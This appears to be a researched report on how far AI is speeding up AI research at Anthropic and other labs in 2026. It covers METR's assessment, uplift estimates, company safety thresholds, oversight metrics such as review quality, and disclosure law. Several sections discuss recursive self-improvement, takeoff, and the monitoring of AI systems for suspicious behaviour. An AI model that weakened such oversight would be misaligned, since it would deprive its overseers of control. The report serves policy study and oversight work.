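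METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may contribute little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. On one wording, the median estimate for value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

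Even the lower figures are open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. Two of the seven had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

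Anthropic's internal polls produce higher numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also suggested leaving such polls out of Anthropic's reports if the company didn't think they meant much. METR (2026) had already found that a smaller Anthropic survey gave "little evidence" about risk, partly because of its framing and sample size. METR recommends asking managers how much more value their teams produce, since managers have to judge whether AI tools are worth the money anyway.

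### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the pace of research directly avoids having to ask people what they would have done without AI. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models.

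METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

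METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, a company can roughly double its pace while people still do or direct the most important work.

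The evidence for the 80% is almost entirely secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either.

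Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Any bias could run in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to look fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration would support him. But the company had promised to act if its pace doubled, which gave it a reason to want a lower number.

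Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

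### A faster trend or a single jump?

A single unusually good model can make a trend look faster than it is. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a new model adds a one-off jump of 10 points. The pace is the same before and after the jump, but a straight line fitted to models spread evenly over that year would rise at 30 points a year, twice the true rate.

Something like this may have happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a line of models above Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend, while Opus 4.7 was about one point above it, within the margin of error. If using Mythos internally had already sped up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 might have been further above the trend, although there may not have been enough time for that.

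METR had access to unreleased models as well as public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue on the steeper path. Including the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

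The internal models' results are also consistent with a mixture of the two. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. Forecasts based on this version would show progress about 14% slower than those based on the 1.9-fold slope, because there may not be another jump of that size every year. Both versions are based on a handful of models.

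Progress had also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models probably can't explain METR's result, because they raised the pace during 2024 and METR's baseline period already includes most of their effect. A newer change in training could have sped up progress again after October 2025, but only the redacted evidence could show whether one did.

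### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capabilities index had kept rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

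AI wrote a similar share of the code at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's index showed no acceleration. This is a good reason not to infer the pace of AI research from the share of code that AI writes.

Both companies' findings could be correct, since Anthropic may get more out of AI than Google DeepMind does. The findings may also differ less than they seem to, because METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic, 1.1, would look like a steady trend to most observers. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and nobody has published an analysis that applies one method to both companies' internal data.

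On 29 November, The News International published remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, who called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is much less than a loop that runs without people. His remarks don't strictly contradict the October report, because AI can contribute a great deal without speeding up progress if its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. AI's contribution may also have grown in the weeks between the report and the interview. An interview is weaker evidence than an index tracked over time, so the October finding deserves more weight until the lab publishes newer figures.

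OpenAI published figures on its own research in September 2026, and by the end of the year AI systems there ran much of the training of experimental models. Like the share of code, this shows how much of the work AI does, but not how much sooner better models arrive. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying.

### From pace to uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this multiplier at perhaps ten. She works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

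**Software is only part of progress.** Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because better software gets more out of that power. Suppose that progress used to be 10 points a year, with 5 from each source. Doubling it to 20 while compute still contributes 5 requires 15 points from software, three times as many as before. In general, if software supplies a share s of progress and the growth of compute stays the same, doubling the total requires software progress to be

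1 + 1/s

times as fast. This gives 3 when s is 1/2 and 2.5 when s is 2/3. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

**Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers.** If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour, as long as compute keeps growing as it did before. Speeding up software progress by a factor of 2 to 3, Cotra's range, would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

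**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra accounts for several months of this effect and arrives at about 10.

The last step can matter more than the other two. Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year, that it now improves twice as fast, and that the returns to research effort (r) are 1. After six months, software is about 1.73 times as efficient as on the old trend, and each further advance takes 1.73 times as much effort. Sustaining the doubled pace then takes 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5, times as much research effort, which requires 12 times as much labour. If software progress is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 81 times as much labour. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that, so the most demanding assumptions can't all be right.

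The result also depends heavily on how much AI has really changed the pace. The next table uses an s of 1/2, gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace because of AI | Software progress needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
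| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x or 3x, and these correspond to almost a tenfold difference in labour. We therefore can't tell from the index alone whether Anthropic's researchers have an uplift of 3x or 25x.

Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. Their reports match the formula's result, but this is weak evidence because the developers in METR's study misjudged a far smaller effect, and a formula with this many uncertain inputs could match a wide range of reports.

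A tenfold uplift in this sense is also a much bigger gain than having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed by hiring any number of people.

### From code to uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had reached a lower figure a few months earlier by starting from Anthropic's code. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, code output has risen M-fold, and AI hasn't helped with anything else, a standard economic formula gives

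uplift = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace a researcher's other work. Kwa found that changing this assumption made surprisingly little difference to the uplift. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would spend less of their time coding, perhaps 17%. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make them 23 times as fast at coding. The time they saved would go to other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code easily replaces other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. AI would then need to make them only about four times as fast at it, and the uplift would be 3.07.

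The quality of the code matters more. AI probably helps least with the most important code. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5. But if AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, the basic figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

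Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this conclusion. The calculation depends on researchers writing extra code only when it is worth their time, but they might instead write it because working with AI is fun. A commenter on Kwa's post said their team could test product ideas much faster than before, but found good ones about as often. If AI research works the same way, much of the extra code tests ideas that were never going to succeed.

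Kwa and Cotra also mean different things by doubling progress. Kwa means doubling the speed of research, and used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which that speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra means that the models improve twice as fast, and part of their improvement comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not sped up. If software supplies half of progress, research that is 1.8 times as fast improves the models only about 1.4 times as fast.

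Part of the remaining gap probably reflects real change, because Kwa's figures describe the second quarter of 2026, while METR's visit ended in late October, after Anthropic's staff had begun using stronger models. Even so, METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

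### How much was extra compute?

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments followed its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is wrong. A company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips, because the extra ideas are worthless without the compute to test them. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this added compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%.

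Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. Doubling both labour and experiment compute makes research twice as fast, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR found that training compute did not grow faster, but experiment compute may still have done so, because a company can spend more on experiments without changing how much it spends on its largest training runs.

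The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for predicting a takeoff on existing chips, since the company's chip supply could not keep pace if AI progress sped up many times over. Counting this way would also mean that Anthropic's researchers needed a smaller uplift than Cotra calculated, because extra compute caused part of the acceleration.

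Forecasts for 2027 depend on which figure is right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates unchanged. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, it has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though earlier in the year the scenario's team had judged that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. All of them now expect AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. On Tadepalli's figure, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.4, and part of the remaining acceleration would end when Anthropic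 could no longer expand its experiments.

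## Which thresholds have been set, and have any been crossed?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for automated AI research. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for the same danger, but the three companies measure different things and promise different responses.

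### Three companies' triggers

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Trigger | What counts as reaching it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost | Security research, monitoring of AI development, externally reviewed reports |
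| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | The same |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strong protection against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
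| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a reviewed argument that the model is safe to use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Anthropic tracks its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with other internal data. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

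OpenAI tests models partly on problems from its own work, including some that once delayed a major project by at least a day. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides under the oversight of a board committee. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the High level. It has since released much stronger models, so the February judgement doesn't show whether its models had reached that level by December.

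Google DeepMind uses tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a trigger, and an internal body reviews the safeguards. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had reached neither trigger. In October 2026 it found no significant speed-up, which suggests that it still hadn't met the acceleration trigger, though Koray Kavukcuoglu's remarks a month later leave some doubt. At all three companies, insiders decide whether the company has crossed its own thresholds.

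The same AI could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Thomas Kwa estimated that AI had multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. That increase would arguably pass OpenAI's High level, which is equivalent to giving each researcher a capable assistant, because one assistant would rarely do more than double a researcher's output. But it would make models improve well under twice as fast, which falls short of Anthropic's acceleration trigger.

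### From ability to pace

Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic compared each model with a list of capability thresholds, such as doing the job of an entry-level researcher. It could deploy a model that passed a threshold only with stronger safeguards. The February 2026 version instead referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified this definition in April after readers said it could be clearer.

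The change makes sense because research can speed up greatly while people still do part of every job, so a company that waits for a model to replace its researchers may wait too long. Testing individual models is also becoming less informative. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain. At double the pace, one year brings two years' gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

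To reach the trigger, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If an index normally rose by 10 points a year, but a new training method once raised that to 15 for three generations, the trigger would be 30 points a year, not 20. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues. However, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one.

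### How Anthropic reached its decision

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Even with 16 actual noes, about one in six of the wider staff could still have disagreed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

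In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two and still rated the risk as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the document, the company was less sure than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible, since a claim can be plausible but still probably false.

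Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising what it told investors. Zinner compared the documents:

- **26 October:** The original filing warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- **2 November:** The company added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** In the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
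- **10 November:** A second amendment announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall progress.

On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress had roughly doubled and thought AI was the main reason, and the policy requires only a plausible link to automation. Cotra's argument relied on progress that had already happened. Four days later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion on different grounds.

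Anthropic had reasonable grounds for not declaring that past progress alone met the threshold. METR's main estimate was just below two, and some other analyses of the data gave much lower figures. METR also compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy requires comparing it with the fastest sustained pace, which could be higher. The documents of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because one assesses a single model and the other looks ahead to models not yet released.

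Relying on a forecast also let Anthropic act sooner. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubling learns about it late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected. Its forecasts for those models were among the material that METR could not publish.

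### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic's policy contains four main plans for this threshold, besides regular reports that at least one outside expert must review. The company will fund ambitious security research and examine its models more thoroughly for dangerous tendencies. It will keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also planned to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October with an automated system, which it tested on safeguards against biological weapons.

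None of these plans limits how fast research may go. Their detailed goals are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes those goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed group nor an insider, even the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing their models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other developers don't, because it fears that less careful developers would then set the pace.

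It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also aims to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Both conditions are hard to meet while several companies are closely matched and secretive about their research.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In an essay published at the same time, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether.

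Pausing releases doesn't by itself slow a takeoff, because a company can keep using unreleased models in its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set itself that deadline for a policy framework on governing the speed of research. The company therefore met a threshold based on pace before it had finished its proposals for controlling it.

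### What outsiders could measure

Outsiders would rely less on a company's own judgment if they could see the data behind it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics for the share of AI research that AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work.

The capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing power and other equipment instead of people. A company that spends $2 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing for research has a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over the work, the share should rise towards 100%, because the company pays to run AI researchers instead of hiring human ones. But it also rises if human researchers run larger experiments. Observers would need to know what the computing power is used for to tell which is happening, so the list also includes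 how companies distribute it.

Records of how researchers spend their time would show which work still needs people. If researchers write less code but spend as long as ever choosing experiments, they are still directing the research. If they also stop choosing experiments, the company is much closer to a closed loop. The records could also show whether people are keeping up with the work they have to review. If a team spends 1,000 hours a week reviewing 1,000 code changes, it spends an average of an hour on each. If AI raises the number of changes to 8,000 but review time stays the same, the average falls to seven and a half minutes.

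A third metric measures how well that review works. The company rechecks a sample of AI-produced work that people approved and counts the errors they missed. If 3% of approved changes contain a serious error, a team that approves 8,000 changes a week lets through 240 flawed ones. This takes more effort than most of the other metrics but tests oversight directly. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if such errors became more common while AI was making more high-stakes decisions.

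Companies may not want to publish these figures, so the paper suggests that governments collect some of them confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a takeoff at one company. If one of five similar companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the total would rise by only 20%.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, recommends watching three kinds of indicator: general AI abilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. The workshop's organisers warned that such data may not settle the argument. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI completed with little supervision had reached 26% by August. One side could see this as a quarter of the way to full automation, while the other could reply that AI did the easiest quarter first.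 The figures would be more useful if both sides said in advance what they expected the share to be a year later.

### What the law requires

California comes closest to requiring reports on AI used inside companies. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophe mainly by its damage, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident, so a company whose research suddenly doubled in speed would not necessarily have to report it.

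New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. But the EU's obligations mostly apply to models put on the European market, so they may not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory.

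In December 2026, no US federal statute required companies to report on automated research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was voluntary, though Amodei notes that it encouraged companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. The state and EU rules described here don't specifically require a company to report how fast its models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI.

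California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy aren't necessarily enforceable.

### Precise and vague thresholds

A precise threshold can fail to measure the danger it was set for. Anthropic's old test of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher was fairly specific, but AI could double the pace of research without passing it. One version of OpenAI's Critical level can only be confirmed late, because it requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm this, it would already have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

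A vague threshold is easier to explain away because people can disagree indefinitely about whether progress is "substantially" faster or whether an AI is as helpful as a very good engineer, and those who decide often have a commercial interest in continuing. A numerical threshold helps only if people can measure the quantity well. The pace of 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's private August report is hardly less dangerous than a pace of two, but the difference could decide whether a company has to act.

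Whether a company must act can depend on where the burden of proof lies. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. Given this result, a company would not have to act if the rule applies only when its best estimate exceeds two, but it would if the rule applies unless it can show that the chance of exceeding two is below 10%. The second rule would cause more false alarms, so it would suit responses that are easy to carry out, such as more frequent reports or a visit from outside reviewers.

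Similarly, Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. For example, a company might report confidentially to the government once progress was 1.5 times as fast, and limit the computing power for automated research once it was three times as fast. A dispute over whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1 would then matter much less.

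Thresholds also need updating as AI changes, which gives companies a chance to weaken them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Requiring six months' notice of any change would make it harder for a company to loosen a threshold just before reaching it. But if AI progress were doubling in speed, the old threshold could be out of date before the new one took effect. An outside body that could approve urgent changes would avoid that delay, if it had access to the company's internal data.
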